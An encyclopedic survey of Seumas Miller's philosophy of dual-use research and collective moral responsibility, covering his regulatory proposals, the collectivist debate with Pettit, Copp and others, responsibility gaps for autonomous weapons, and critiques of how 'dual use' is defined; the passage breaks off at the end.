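# Reception and criticism of Seumas Miller's ethics of dual-use and security technology

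## What does Seumas Miller argue about dual-use science and technology?

Seumas Miller is an Australian philosopher who writes about social institutions, policing, war and technology. He is professor of philosophy at Charles Sturt University in Canberra and holds research posts at Oxford and at Delft University of Technology. He has written 22 books and more than 250 articles, according to the biographical note accompanying *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies.

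Part of Miller's work concerns dual-use research and technology, which is made for good ends but can help other people do harm on a large scale. (An older sense of the term covers anything with both a civilian and a military use.) Miller argues that scientists, firms and governments share a moral responsibility to prevent such harm. He also argues that this responsibility belongs to individual people, who hold it together, and never to a university, company or state as an entity separate from its members.

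Miller developed his argument across five main publications, reusing and revising material from one to the next. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and the bioethicist Michael Selgelid (2007) classified the experiments that raise the dilemma and compared ways of regulating them. They published a book under the same title in 2008. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Miller (2013) combined this work with a theory of collective responsibility from his earlier books on social action and institutions. He extended this account to the chemical, nuclear and computing industries in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018). In *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, Miller and his Charles Sturt colleague Terry Bossomaier (2024) treat the defence of computer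 systems as largely a matter of people meeting their collective responsibilities.

### The dilemma and the principle behind it

Miller's usual example is Australian research on mousepox, a viral disease of mice. The scientists hoped to develop a treatment that would sterilize mice and so limit mouse plagues in parts of the country, but their work led instead to a highly virulent strain of mousepox. Smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses, so the result, published in 2001, suggested that a terrorist group might one day produce a strain of smallpox that existing vaccines could not stop.

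Miller and Selgelid find good reasons on both sides. The research served a useful end and the scientists meant no harm, but someone else might misuse the result. Miller's 2013 chapter describes the choice as one between "intentionally doing good and foreseeably providing others with the means to do evil". He uses the word "dilemma" loosely, for a choice in which every option has a significant moral drawback, even if there are more than two options and one is clearly better than the rest. Sometimes the disagreement is partly about facts. When scientists made a more transmissible strain of H5N1 bird flu, defenders of the work expected it to help with vaccines and opponents did not. Miller observes that if the opponents were right, the justification for the research fails.

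Almost any object could be used for some bad purpose, so Miller has to limit what counts as dual-use. A baseball bat does not count, because hitting people with solid objects is not a new way to harm them and does not work on a large scale. The Chernobyl disaster does not count because no malicious second user caused it, and a gun does not count because its makers design it to do harm. Miller and Bossomaier narrow the definition further. A single act of use must be able to cause the large-scale harm, and the original developers could typically have foreseen it. Biosecurity scholars have disputed where to set these limits.

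The dilemma rests on what Miller calls the no means to harm principle: one should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm. He derives it from the more basic rule against doing harm. The principle assumes that the means in question really is a means to great harm, and that the recipients will do great harm given the chance. Other considerations can override it. For instance, Miller thinks it is permissible to give guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others.

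Future harms are uncertain, so applying the principle takes judgement, and the second assumption is usually harder to judge. In the mousepox case, a microbiologist could estimate whether the same technique would work on smallpox. It was harder to judge whether anyone hostile could obtain smallpox, since, as Miller and Selgelid point out, the relevant intelligence is classified. They divide the general problem among three kinds of expert. Biologists can say whether research is likely to produce something dangerous, security specialists whether a hostile state or group is likely to use it, and public health experts how many people would then fall ill or die. They consider multiplying the probability of an outcome by its badness a crude measure of danger that leaves out rights.

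Miller and Selgelid hold that one of those rights, the human right to seek the truth by reasoning with others, weighs in favour of the research, and that universities give this right its institutional form. The right to life can override it, but anyone who wants to censor a particular finding has to show that it carries a high risk of misuse, and a general worry about bioterrorism is not enough.

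### From joint action to joint responsibility

Miller argues that because the means to harm in these cases is essentially knowledge, which scientists produce together, they should also work together to prevent its misuse. His account starts from joint action, in which several people act interdependently toward a shared end. Examples include two laboratory assistants lifting equipment onto a bench and workers building the Empire State Building.

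He calls the shared end a "collective end", meaning an end that each participant has as an individual and that none realises alone. Each person's act helps bring it about, perhaps only slightly. Each acts on condition that the others act, and has the end on condition that the others have it. They all believe, correctly, that they are pursuing it and that the others believe so too. They need not share any feeling or desire.

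Miller follows the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in holding that science fits this description. Researchers choose their own problems, but they build on past work, adjust to what their colleagues are doing and depend on others to replicate their results.

Miller adds layers to his account of joint action to cover large organisations. In a battle, the members of a mortar squad jointly destroy the enemy's guns, a group of pilots jointly provides air cover and an infantry platoon jointly takes ground. Each of these joint actions has its own collective end, and together they make up a higher-level joint action whose end is to defeat the enemy. Miller describes the human genome project the same way, as many connected joint projects by hundreds of scientists in cooperating organisations. This layered account lets him say that an army won a battle without treating the army as an agent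 in its own right.

The account also depends on what ends people have. Miller and Feltes (2021), in *Collective responsibility and counter-terrorism*, note that some soldiers may fight only to avoid being shot for desertion. Victory is not among their ends, so the account does not straightforwardly make them jointly responsible for it.

Miller distinguishes natural, institutional and moral responsibility. People have natural responsibility for what they do intentionally, for a reason and under their own control. A scientist who repeats a routine experiment has it even when nothing moral is at stake. Institutional responsibility comes with a role, so a laboratory assistant whose job includes cleaning the test tubes is responsible for cleaning them even if he never does. Either kind becomes moral responsibility when the act, or an outcome the person could foresee, matters morally. The person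 may then deserve praise or blame, unless they have a good excuse or lack the capacity for moral judgement. Institutional duties can also conflict with moral ones. Miller and Feltes cite the police of apartheid South Africa, whose legal duties included enforcing morally repugnant laws.

Collective moral responsibility follows the same pattern, with joint actions in place of individual ones. If several people are naturally or institutionally responsible for a joint action, and the action or its foreseeable outcome is morally significant, then they are jointly morally responsible for it. Each person is individually responsible for their own contribution, and is responsible for the outcome on condition that the others are too. Miller and Bossomaier attribute this joint responsibility neither to a body such as the Australian government itself nor to each member independently of the rest. Critics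 of individualism doubt that this account covers everything for which we hold groups responsible.

To show how joint responsibility works, Miller imagines five men who each stab a sixth man once, killing him. No single stabbing was necessary or sufficient for the death, but Miller holds each man fully responsible for it, morally and legally, jointly with the other four. A person therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that the victim would have died anyway. Miller allows that small contributions sometimes bring only a small responsibility, as when a very large number of people each add a little over a long period, and he gives the scientists of the genome project as an example.

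The five men all took part in the killing, whereas the scientists in a dual-use case take no part in the attack that someone else later makes. Miller also distinguishes these scientists from those in weapons programmes. Scientists who worked on biological weapons had the weapons as their collective end, so they are directly and jointly responsible for the weapons' existence and indirectly implicated in any harm from their use. Scientists whose well-meant discovery someone else turns into a weapon may have a diminished responsibility for the harm, because another person's choice intervenes, but they can still be responsible. Miller says that in many such cases people are responsible for jointly failing to take adequate precautions. Miller (2025) reasons similarly about autonomous weapons, giving designers, manufacturers and operators a share of the joint responsibility for bad outcomes if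 they knew how unpredictable a weapon was.

Miller accepts that people may have no collective moral responsibility for a foreseeable outcome that is improbable, lies in the distant future and involves many intervening agents. He names the three conditions together and sets no threshold for any of them. This makes it unclear whether people are responsible for the worst uses of much basic research, since someone can usually imagine those uses but they are often improbable and many steps away.

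### Regulation, and who should decide

A scientist's responsibilities can also conflict. Someone in a biodefence laboratory may have an institutional duty to study pathogens that resist vaccines, and as a human being she shares a duty not to give others the means of mass killing. Miller does not leave such conflicts to individual conscience. His 2013 chapter lists five regulatory measures:

- **Physical security:** compulsory rules for the storage and transport of pathogens and for access to samples, equipment and laboratories.
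- **Licensing:** permission for only certain public and private laboratories to use certain dual-use techniques, and perhaps licences for DNA synthesisers.
- **Training:** compulsory education for researchers and other staff.
- **Personnel checks:** no access to virulent pathogens for, say, a known member of a terrorist organisation.
- **Limits on dissemination:** restrictions on who may learn the details of dangerous findings.

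Miller has few doubts about physical security and training, but he is more worried about personnel checks. In their 2007 article, he and Selgelid objected to officials prying into the lives of biology students and suggested vetting only the staff of licensed laboratories. Miller calls the question of dissemination extremely difficult. He and Selgelid distinguish findings that someone could apply directly to a harmful purpose from findings that would first need much further research. They consider censorship a serious option for directly applicable findings, but think scientists with security clearance should still be able to replicate the work.

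The 2007 article also compares five answers to the question of who should decide.

| Option | Who decides what research may go ahead | Who decides on publication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual autonomy | The researcher | Researchers and editors | Reject |
| 2. Institutional control | University biosafety committees; firms and government centres for their own work | Researchers and editors in universities; firms and government centres for their own work | Reject |
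| 3. Institutional and governmental control | The same bodies, under compulsory licensing, training and personnel checks | Researchers and editors in universities; firms and government centres for their own work | Acceptable |
| 4. Independent authority | A body of scientists, security experts and ethicists, which takes the hard cases from local committees | The independent authority | Acceptable |
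| 5. Governmental control | Government | Government | Reject |

Miller and Selgelid reject individual autonomy because scientists have a record of abuses, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, lack security expertise, and have careers that reward publication. They argue that institutional control without licensing or vetting leaves dangerous materials too easy to obtain, and that governments tend to overvalue security and enlarge their own control. They find no decisive reason to choose between the third and fourth options. An independent authority would reduce bias and bring in security knowledge, but the risk of a publication ban might drive scientists away from important fields. They ask for more detailed designs of both options.

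By 2013 Miller had become more interested in why any such arrangement might fail, and his explanation is competition. A firm that ought to forgo a risky experiment may run it because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so. Its scientists may accept the "no means to harm" principle but, as employees, have no say in the decision. Competition for status and funds has similar effects on university researchers' judgement. Governments may not correct this, because they also compete with one another, each wants its own laboratories to keep up, and no enforceable international law binds them.

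Miller also describes a form of free riding in which an authoritarian state could use the open literature, publish nothing of its own and then pull ahead. Defenders of open science expect openness to keep well-meaning researchers ahead of secretive ones. These are problems for his own theory of joint action as much as for regulators. If each party will hold back only if the others do, joint action depends on an assurance that rivalry removes.

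### The web of prevention

If no single decision-maker is reliable, it makes sense to have several safeguards. Miller adopts the idea of a web of prevention, a set of overlapping safeguards that different people and institutions run, none sufficient alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had earlier put this idea at the centre of a public appeal in September 2002. Its August 2003 leaflet about the appeal, *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, complained that people in a position to help too often attended to only one part of the solution, such as the Biological Weapons Convention or disease surveillance. The ICRC wanted concerted action across fields ranging from criminal law and industrial control to public health and scientific codes of conduct.

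Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, credits the Red Cross with introducing the concept. Novossiolova and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention*, date it to the early 1990s, when it referred to the policies needed against biological and toxin weapons. Both accounts may be right if the Red Cross popularized a term that specialists already knew.

Miller adds an explanation of why people owe one another such a web. In Miller and Bossomaier's view, the web embodies a collective moral responsibility through roles that carry duties. A manager must introduce protection against computer viruses, an employee must guard a password, and a specialist team must respond to attacks. Within an organisation, their work forms layers of joint action.

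Miller and Bossomaier use the term "chain of responsibility" for cases where one group must finish its task before another can begin. For example, detectives establish who committed a crime, and a jury then decides on legal guilt. Both groups have, or should have, the further aim that courts convict the guilty and not the innocent, and they share responsibility for achieving it.

The biological model must be adapted to fit computer networks. Powerful states attack one another's systems, so Miller and Bossomaier expect several webs of prevention, partly at odds with one another, rather than a single global one. They also think a state may justifiably keep cyberweapons as a deterrent and use them in self-defence, whereas it is arguably wrong to use biological weapons even in reply to a biological attack. They count such cyberweapons as part of the web, and concede that this stretches the meaning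 of "prevention".

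## Can collective responsibility be explained through individuals alone?

Miller thinks it can, but collectivists disagree. They hold that a group can itself be morally responsible, over and above its members, and some think this is possible even when no member is at fault.

The dispute is mostly about blame for past harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes this from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should repair a harm and prevent it from happening again. Forward-looking responsibility raises fewer doubts about whether groups can act. Miller's work on dual-use research is largely about prevention, so a collectivist could accept many of his recommendations. His individualism matters most after a disaster, when people must decide who is to blame. Only a few philosophers have criticised his individualism by name, and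 their examples are committees and governments, not laboratories.

### The case against blaming the group

In 2005 Miller and the Finnish philosopher Pekka Mäkelä published an article criticising the collectivists Margaret Gilbert, Russell Hardin and Philip Pettit. Mäkelä had already criticised Gilbert in an article of his own in 2000, and he developed the criticism of Pettit in another in 2007. His doctoral thesis, *Collective Responsibility* (Mäkelä 2013), reprints these articles and sets out the argument that he and Miller oppose. Its premises are that moral responsibility requires an agent and that some organised groups are agents, because they have beliefs, form intentions and act on them. Its conclusion is that such groups can bear moral responsibility in their own right.

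Mäkelä's main objection is that being an agent is not enough for moral responsibility. A dog acts, but nobody holds it morally responsible. A moral agent must also understand moral reasons and be able to control what it does in the light of them. Pettit agrees, and gives three conditions: the agent is autonomous and faces a choice between better and worse, it can judge which is which, and it can choose on the basis of that judgement. Mäkelä accepts these conditions for the sake of argument and grants that some groups are agents. But he argues that groups lack the autonomy and control that would make it fair to blame them, because of the way they are constituted. A group might then resemble a child, whose interests count but whom we do not hold fully responsible. Pettit could reply that a group exercises control through its members.

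Gilbert's collectivism starts from how people ordinarily talk about doing things together. Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, describes two women, Beth and Mary, out on a walk. If Mary draws ahead, Beth has the standing to rebuke her, and neither may leave without the other's agreement. Gilbert doubts that private intentions could explain this, however well they match. She explains it by a joint commitment. The two openly show that they are ready to commit themselves together, and afterwards neither can cancel the commitment alone. People act together when they are jointly committed to pursue a goal "as a body" and enough of them act on that commitment. They can also be jointly committed to a belief, so a group may believe something that no member personally believes.

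For Gilbert, a group is to blame if it did something horrible without being forced to, and knew or should have known that the act was horrible. The group's blame does not settle whether any particular member is guilty. In one of her examples, Jack and Jim set a fire in a dry Californian valley. Jack agreed because he thought Jim would otherwise attack him, and Jim agreed because someone else had threatened him. Perhaps neither is personally to blame, though they started the fire together. Gilbert denies that this is "spooky", since her groups are only people with commitments to one another.

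Mäkelä replies that joint commitment does not show that a group can be responsible independently of its members, and that Gilbert's account has counterintuitive results. The fire seems to be an example. For Gilbert, whether the pair acted under duress depends on whether they were jointly committed to believing in a threat, so two frightened men who never mention their fear can make up a group that acts freely. There is also an obvious individual to blame, the person who threatened Jim. Gilbert's essay does not discuss Miller, but her criticism of other philosophers who build joint action out of personal intentions would apply to him too, because his collective ends are ends that individuals have.

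### A committee that decides what no member believes

Pettit's case for collectivism rests on a puzzle about voting. Szigeti (2014) gives a clear version in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* In this version, a university grants tenure, a permanent post, to candidates who are excellent in research, teaching and service, and to no one else. Three committee members judge a candidate as follows.

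| | Excellent in research? | Excellent in teaching? | Excellent in service? | Grant tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, two of the three members think the candidate met it. If the committee votes on the conditions and follows the results, it grants her tenure, although all three members think she should not have it. If it votes directly on tenure, it unanimously turns her down, despite the majority on each condition.

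Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can, for every possible set of individual judgements, both respond to the members' views on each issue and give the group a consistent and complete set of judgements.

Pettit concludes that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes depart from what its members think. If it does so reliably, over time and in line with its earlier decisions, he thinks it has a mind of its own in the sense that matters, and can be as fit to be held responsible as a person. Suppose the decision wrongs someone, such as a rival candidate for the post, though each member judged honestly and opposed the result. If we blame neither the members nor the committee, Pettit says, there is a "deficit in the accounting books". He also worries that people would have an incentive to set up organisations to do harm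 without any of them being fully responsible.

David Copp argues that there must be group agents because we are sometimes right to blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame any of its members. He calls this moral independence of groups the collective moral autonomy thesis. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, distinguishes two versions of it. Both use the idea of pro tanto responsibility, which means there are grounds for praise or blame that an excuse or justification could still defeat. In the weak version, the group is responsible after every excuse has been considered, while its members have only pro tanto responsibility, which their excuses defeat. In the strong version, the group is responsible although no member has even pro tanto responsibility.

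### Copp, Miller and Ludwig

In 2007 the *Journal of Social Philosophy* published Copp's defence of the thesis with replies by the American philosopher Kirk Ludwig and by Miller, whose reply was titled "Against the Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis". In Copp's first example, a prime minister releases a dangerous prisoner because a gunman will otherwise kill her. Copp holds that the threat to her life excuses her but not the government, so the government is responsible and she is not.

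Miller answers that the prime minister has obligations both in her office and as an individual. As prime minister she ought to have refused, but as an individual she had an excuse, so she is morally responsible but not blameworthy. Her colleagues did not know what was happening and could not have prevented it. Miller concludes that the government may be institutionally responsible but is not morally responsible. Ludwig considers the prime minister blameworthy, because her office requires her to put its duties before her own safety, but he sees no point in blaming her.

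Botting objects that Miller assumes what he needs to prove. Miller argues from the innocence of the members to the innocence of the government, but Copp's claim is that a government can be at fault when its members are not. Botting accepts the weak thesis based on this example, because a private reason, such as fear for one's life, can excuse a person without excusing the institution. He adds that someone ought to be a fitting target for our disapproval. The gunman, who is an individual, seems the best candidate.

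In Copp's second example, a prison board votes down a proposal to improve security, and people die in a riot. One member, Carol, voted for the proposal, while the other three had good private reasons for voting against it. Miller holds all four morally responsible because, in his view, anyone who takes part in a decision procedure shares responsibility for the result unless, perhaps, they dispute it afterwards or withdraw. Botting thinks Copp could accept this and still say that the members' reasons excuse them.

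The third example is a tenure committee. In Copp's version, the committee tells the candidate that majorities found him excellent in all three areas, then votes directly on tenure and rejects him. Copp stipulates that the people who designed the procedure could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. He says that the university has treated the candidate unfairly but no individual is to blame. Miller replies that if the university ought to adopt a better procedure and grant tenure, the committee ought to as well, and that this obligation outweighs the members' obligation to follow a procedure they now know to be unsound.

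Miller also gives a general account of voting as a "joint institutional mechanism" built out of joint action. Each member votes on the understanding that the others will too, and all of them share the aim that the winning option takes effect. *Joint Epistemic Action* extends this individualist analysis to voting as a way of forming judgements. On this view, a committee can decide what no member believes, and the decision is still the members' own because they jointly settled on a procedure and agreed to accept its result.

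The members may still not be to blame for the result. Suppose they adopted the procedure in good faith, had never heard of the puzzle, and had no reason to expect an unfair result. Miller could call them jointly responsible but not blameworthy, as he does the prime minister. But Pettit and Copp want to know who deserves the blame, and appealing to the mechanism does not answer that. Miller would have to add that nobody does in such a case. The members stop being innocent once they see a result that all of them oppose, because they can then reopen the question, and if they do not, they are responsible for letting the result stand.

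Copp, Miller and Ludwig each made concessions but kept their main positions. Copp allowed that a group's moral properties might depend on those of its members, and wrote that collectives are not "independent agents". Miller, as Botting reads him, was willing to call the government institutionally responsible. Ludwig accepted that the university might owe the candidate redress even if nobody was to blame. Copp replied to both critics in the same journal in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012), and in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) Ludwig still counts him among the thesis's defenders. Botting accepts the weak thesis but is closer to Miller than that suggests, because he rejects the strong thesis and maintains that a group is responsible only if at least one member has some related responsibility.

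### Individualists who disagree with Miller

Szigeti is an individualist too, but he rejects Miller's reply about the tenure committee. Members can have an obligation to adopt a better procedure only if there is one. List and Pettit's proof shows that any procedure can produce a result someone could object to, so Szigeti thinks nobody did wrong by using the committee's. He answers Pettit by denying that any blame is missing. Either some individual is culpable or no one is, and a group has no more control over the logic of voting than its members do. People who deliberately exploit the puzzle to escape blame are individually culpable for doing so.

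Szigeti still thinks the candidate may have a complaint, because her career depended on something unconnected with her merits. The university can owe her a remedy, such as a repeat vote, a larger committee or a chance to apply again the next year, without having done anything blameworthy. This seems a better answer to Copp's example than Miller's, because it explains why the result looks unfair without blaming anyone.

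Miller's reply is stronger when the committee is deciding about dangerous research. A biosafety committee might approve an experiment only if the laboratory is secure, the benefits are large and no safer method exists. If the votes fall as in the table and the committee votes on each condition separately, it will approve an experiment that all its members oppose. Approving a dangerous experiment by mistake may be far worse than refusing a safe one, so this committee has a strong reason to vote directly on the experiment, or to let any member block it. Szigeti grants that one procedure can be better than another in some circumstances, though he considers this irrelevant to the puzzle. But it matters for blame here, since members who knowingly chose the riskier procedure would be at fault.

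Ludwig differs from Miller over how much responsibility each person bears. He argues that a group's responsibility must consist entirely of its members' responsibilities, because otherwise blaming the group puts no pressure on anyone to change. According to Botting, Ludwig divided responsibility in 2007 in proportion to each person's contribution. In 2019 Ludwig argued against diluting it this way. He imagines ten men who beat another man to death with equally powerful blows, each of them necessary. If each attacker bore a tenth of the responsibility, nobody would be responsible for a whole death, though all ten intended one, and they could reduce their guilt by recruiting more attackers. Ludwig concludes that each is as responsible as if he had acted alone.

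So far this agrees with what Miller says about his five men with knives. But Ludwig also applies the conclusion to harms that people foresee but do not intend, and to harms that millions of people cause together, such as climate change. Miller allows that a very small contribution may bring only a small responsibility. The difference matters for dual-use research, where a dangerous capability may depend on the work of hundreds of scientists. If they are collectively responsible for the harm, then on Ludwig's view each of them is fully responsible for it. On Miller's view, a scientist who supplied a routine measurement can be less responsible than the one who published the decisive step, but Miller offers no rule for how much less.

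Szigeti also warns that treating organisations as persons can increase their power. His example is *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the United States Supreme Court lifted a ban on corporate funding of political advertising. According to Szigeti, the court's main argument was that corporations' interests deserve the same treatment as those of natural persons. He acknowledges that one example does not refute collectivism, and that collectivists could hold companies responsible without giving them a person's right to free speech. But he says they would then have to explain why companies are like persons when it comes to responsibility but not free speech.

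### When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person

A weapon that chooses its own targets might mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one and kill the people inside. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may then be nobody to hold responsible. The programmers could not predict what a machine that learns would do, the commander did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens summarise his worry that such robots would be independent enough for people to deny responsibility for their actions, yet too unlike people to be blamed themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this the most important argument against such weapons, but reject it and defend the weapons' use.

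Miller cites Sparrow and answers that there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility, though there may be one in law or regulation. He holds that politicians and commanders who decide to deploy a weapon they knew or should have known was unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm it does, jointly with any designers, makers and operators who also knew. He adds a precautionary principle for technology that people do not understand well enough to tell whether it will comply with rules such as the ban on targeting civilians. Leaders who ignore the principle are responsible for what follows. The weapon is responsible only causally, as a volcano is, because it cannot recognise innocence or respond to moral reasons. Miller would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but accept some weapons under human supervision, subject to strict conditions.

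Sparrow's article appeared nine years before the 2016 book to which Miller refers for his own answer, and it was not a criticism of Miller. Its objection applies to any view that looks for a responsible human, and is strongest when the people involved had no reason to expect the harm. On Miller's account, no one is responsible in that case, because responsibility requires that people could have foreseen the outcome. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), an article on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that this sort of gap is harmless because an accident that no rational person could have foreseen is morally no different from any other unforeseeable equipment failure in battle.

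The case is harder when the decision to use the weapon was justified and everyone involved took reasonable care, knowing that it would occasionally kill civilians. Miller can still say that the people who deployed it are jointly responsible, but, as with the tenure committee, it is hard to see what any of them should have done differently. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Schieman treats war as a collective activity in which many people might share the blame for a wrongful killing by machines, and finds that prospect more frightening than no one being accountable.

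Isaac Taylor appeals to group agents. If an armed force is itself an agent, it could be to blame even when none of its officers or engineers is. This is an alternative to Miller's answer but does not refute it, because it presupposes the collectivism that Miller rejects. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, a response to one of Taylor's articles, Wood (2024) doubts that such cases will arise often, because some human being is almost always obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. Wood thus reaches much the same conclusion as Miller without needing a theory of joint responsibility.

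Taylor's view lets the victims' families hold the army to account even when every individual has an excuse. Ludwig would object that blaming an army changes nothing unless particular people in it have to act differently. A collectivist might answer that the army can pay compensation and reform its procedures long after the officers involved have retired. On Szigeti's view, the army could owe the families that compensation without being to blame.

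## How have biosecurity scholars used and criticised his account?

Miller's work on dual-use research reached biosecurity scholars mainly through the 2007 article he wrote with Selgelid. Crossref, a registry of academic publications, counted 118 citations of it in May 2026. Some authors take a definition from it, or the general point that many people share responsibility for preventing misuse, but only a handful argue with it.

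### What scholars cite it for

*Consent and its discontents*, a 2025 paper on the British health database UK Biobank, cites Miller and Selgelid for the meaning of "dual-use dilemma" in a sentence close to one of theirs. It then addresses its own problem, that some requests for the data may look acceptable but later serve an objectionable purpose. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, cite the 2008 book in their first footnote for much the same reason. Neither citation depends on Miller's views about responsibility.

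Miller's claim about shared responsibility matters more to *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), an article in *Research Ethics*. "Dual-use research of concern" is the policy category for research that someone could directly misapply to threaten health, security or the environment. The article quotes Miller's 2018 book to support the view that researchers, universities, funders, journals and governments all have duties concerning such research. It then argues that few if any are fulfilling those duties, so the research may be unethical as currently practised. For example, it reports that very few universities have committees to assess dual-use research and few journals have editors with experience of it.

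This argument needs only the premise that responsibility is spread widely. It assigns duties to governments and universities without asking whether such bodies can be morally responsible, and Miller denies that they can. Miller observes that many scientists lack the training and information to judge the risks, but the article makes the minor criticism that he does not say whether those who carry on regardless are acting wrongly. His theory suggests that scientists who know they are untrained would share the blame with the managers who never trained them, because he holds people responsible for jointly failing to take adequate precautions.

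The article says that a lapse by any one party can undermine the whole system. That seems at odds with a web of prevention, in which safeguards overlap so that one can fail without disaster. But in the article's main example, the safeguards overlap only partly. A hurried university committee approves a dangerous influenza experiment, and a journal later publishes the methods. A more careful journal could have withheld the methods, but the researchers would already have done the experiment.

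In *Tempting Fate*, the philosopher Adam Briggle (2009) reviews the 2008 book favourably and recommends it to policymakers and scientists. He considers its comparison of five policy options the most original and useful part. He takes Miller and Selgelid to lean towards an independent authority, although they also accepted a combination of institutional and governmental control. Briggle objects that the authority would consist of scientists, security experts and ethicists, with no lay member. He argues that specialists can become absorbed in cost-benefit calculations, and that a mechanic or a baker might more readily see that it is absurd to resurrect a deadly virus.

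Briggle offers this as a hope and gives no evidence that lay members would be more cautious. But Miller and Selgelid's reasoning gives him some support. They leave the factual questions to experts, but say that people must then use moral reasoning to weigh the benefits against the dangers. Expertise in microbiology gives nobody special authority over that moral judgement.

Much of the direct discussion has taken place among a small group of scholars. David Resnik, John Forge and Nicholas Evans each took up Miller's work on dual use, and all three wrote chapters for *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, which Selgelid co-edited and which includes Miller's 2013 chapter. At the time, Evans was attached to a research centre at Charles Sturt University whose first director was Miller.

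### Resnik and Forge on defining "dual use"

Resnik (2008), a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, responded to the 2007 article in *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, a letter to the journal that published it. He calls the article an excellent overview but objects that it never clearly defines its most important term.

Miller and Selgelid did explain the term in general terms. They distinguished good purposes from harmful ones, military purposes from non-military ones, and the original researchers from the "secondary users" who might misuse their results. But they relied on a list to identify the research that raises the dilemma. Seven of its entries came from a US National Research Council report and covered experiments such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. They added four possible categories, including any experiment with the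 smallpox virus.

Resnik thinks a definition can fail by being too narrow or too wide. It is too narrow if it covers only work on certain biological or chemical agents, because regulators may then overlook other dangerous research. His example is a 2005 paper that used a mathematical model to study how an attacker might contaminate the US milk supply. The US health department asked the journal not to publish it. After meeting officials, the editors published it because they judged that it would help health agencies prevent or limit such an attack. Resnik adds that research could also help people damage buildings, computer networks or power grids. Miller and Selgelid's list includes work that would enable someone to turn a toxin into a weapon, which might just cover the milk paper, but nothing on it covers power grids.

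A definition is too wide if it includes harmless research that has only a remote chance of helping a terrorist. Scientists would then face extra paperwork and delays for little gain in safety. Resnik considers a definition proposed by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. It covers research that people can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to pose a threat. He finds this helpful but asks how probable the misuse must be (above zero, 5% or 10%?) and how much harm amounts to a threat (one death or a hundred, a million dollars or a hundred million?). The same questions apply to any definition that depends on likelihood and harm.

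Forge, a philosopher of science in Sydney, took up Resnik's challenge in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009), which applies the term to research, technologies and physical objects. Forge counts an item as dual-use if weapons development is not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a common fertiliser that can also go into homemade bombs, so Australia restricts its supply.

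Under Forge's definition, the same object can be dual-use in one place and not in another. He assumes that Iceland faces no threat of car bombs, whereas Northern Ireland did and, to a lesser extent, still does. The classification also depends on values, and Forge counts all new weapons as bad, including those that friendly states develop for defence. He admits he has no simple answer to Resnik's question about what kind of threat is enough to make an object dual-use.

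Miller's later work comes closer to a definition. By 2013 he required great harm, a new means of causing it and a malevolent second user, and he excluded accidents. His 2018 book compares three definitions. The first covers anything with both military and civilian uses. The second covers anything that people can use for good or for harm through weapons of mass destruction. The third also includes large-scale harm that involves no weapon. He prefers the third, at least as a starting point, because experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent need not have a military purpose or involve making a weapon. He accepts that any definition will be partly stipulated.

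These changes answer much of Resnik's complaint. Miller's preferred definition is not limited to biology and could cover the milk paper whether or not contaminated milk counts as a weapon. Because it requires great harm, it excludes much of the harmless research that worried Resnik. Miller's definition also gives different results from Forge's. Fertiliser bombs are an old means of harm, so ammonium nitrate would seem to fall outside Miller's category even where governments have good reason to control it.

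None of the definitions sets a numerical threshold.

| | Advisory board | Forge | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely must misuse be? | People can reasonably anticipate it | The risk is sufficiently high, or the threat sufficiently great | The developers could typically have foreseen it |
| How bad must the result be? | A threat to health, agriculture, the environment or materiel | Use in a weapon | Harm on a large scale |

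Miller's answer to the second question rules out a single death, but it does not settle whether a hundred deaths or a particular financial loss would be enough. On the first question, "foreseen" could mean that someone thought of the possibility, or that they thought it likely. The difference matters because people can imagine harmful uses for much research.

A numerical threshold would not necessarily settle whether to regulate a technology. In his chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the psychologist Michael Smithson gives an example in which it is best to regulate a technology if the odds against misuse are shorter than 10 to 1, and otherwise to leave it alone. If experts can say only that the odds lie somewhere between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1, the threshold cannot be used to decide. Miller could reasonably reply that his definition marks out the cases that need a closer look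 and leaves the decision to judgement, but a regulator would still need to know which projects to send for review.

### Evans on the steps between research and its use

In *Dual-use decision making*, Evans (2015) also criticises estimates of likelihood and harm. He quotes the passage of the 2008 book in which Miller and Selgelid multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its disvalue as a crude measure of danger. He finds similar thinking in Resnik and others, so he is criticising a common approach and naming Miller as one example.

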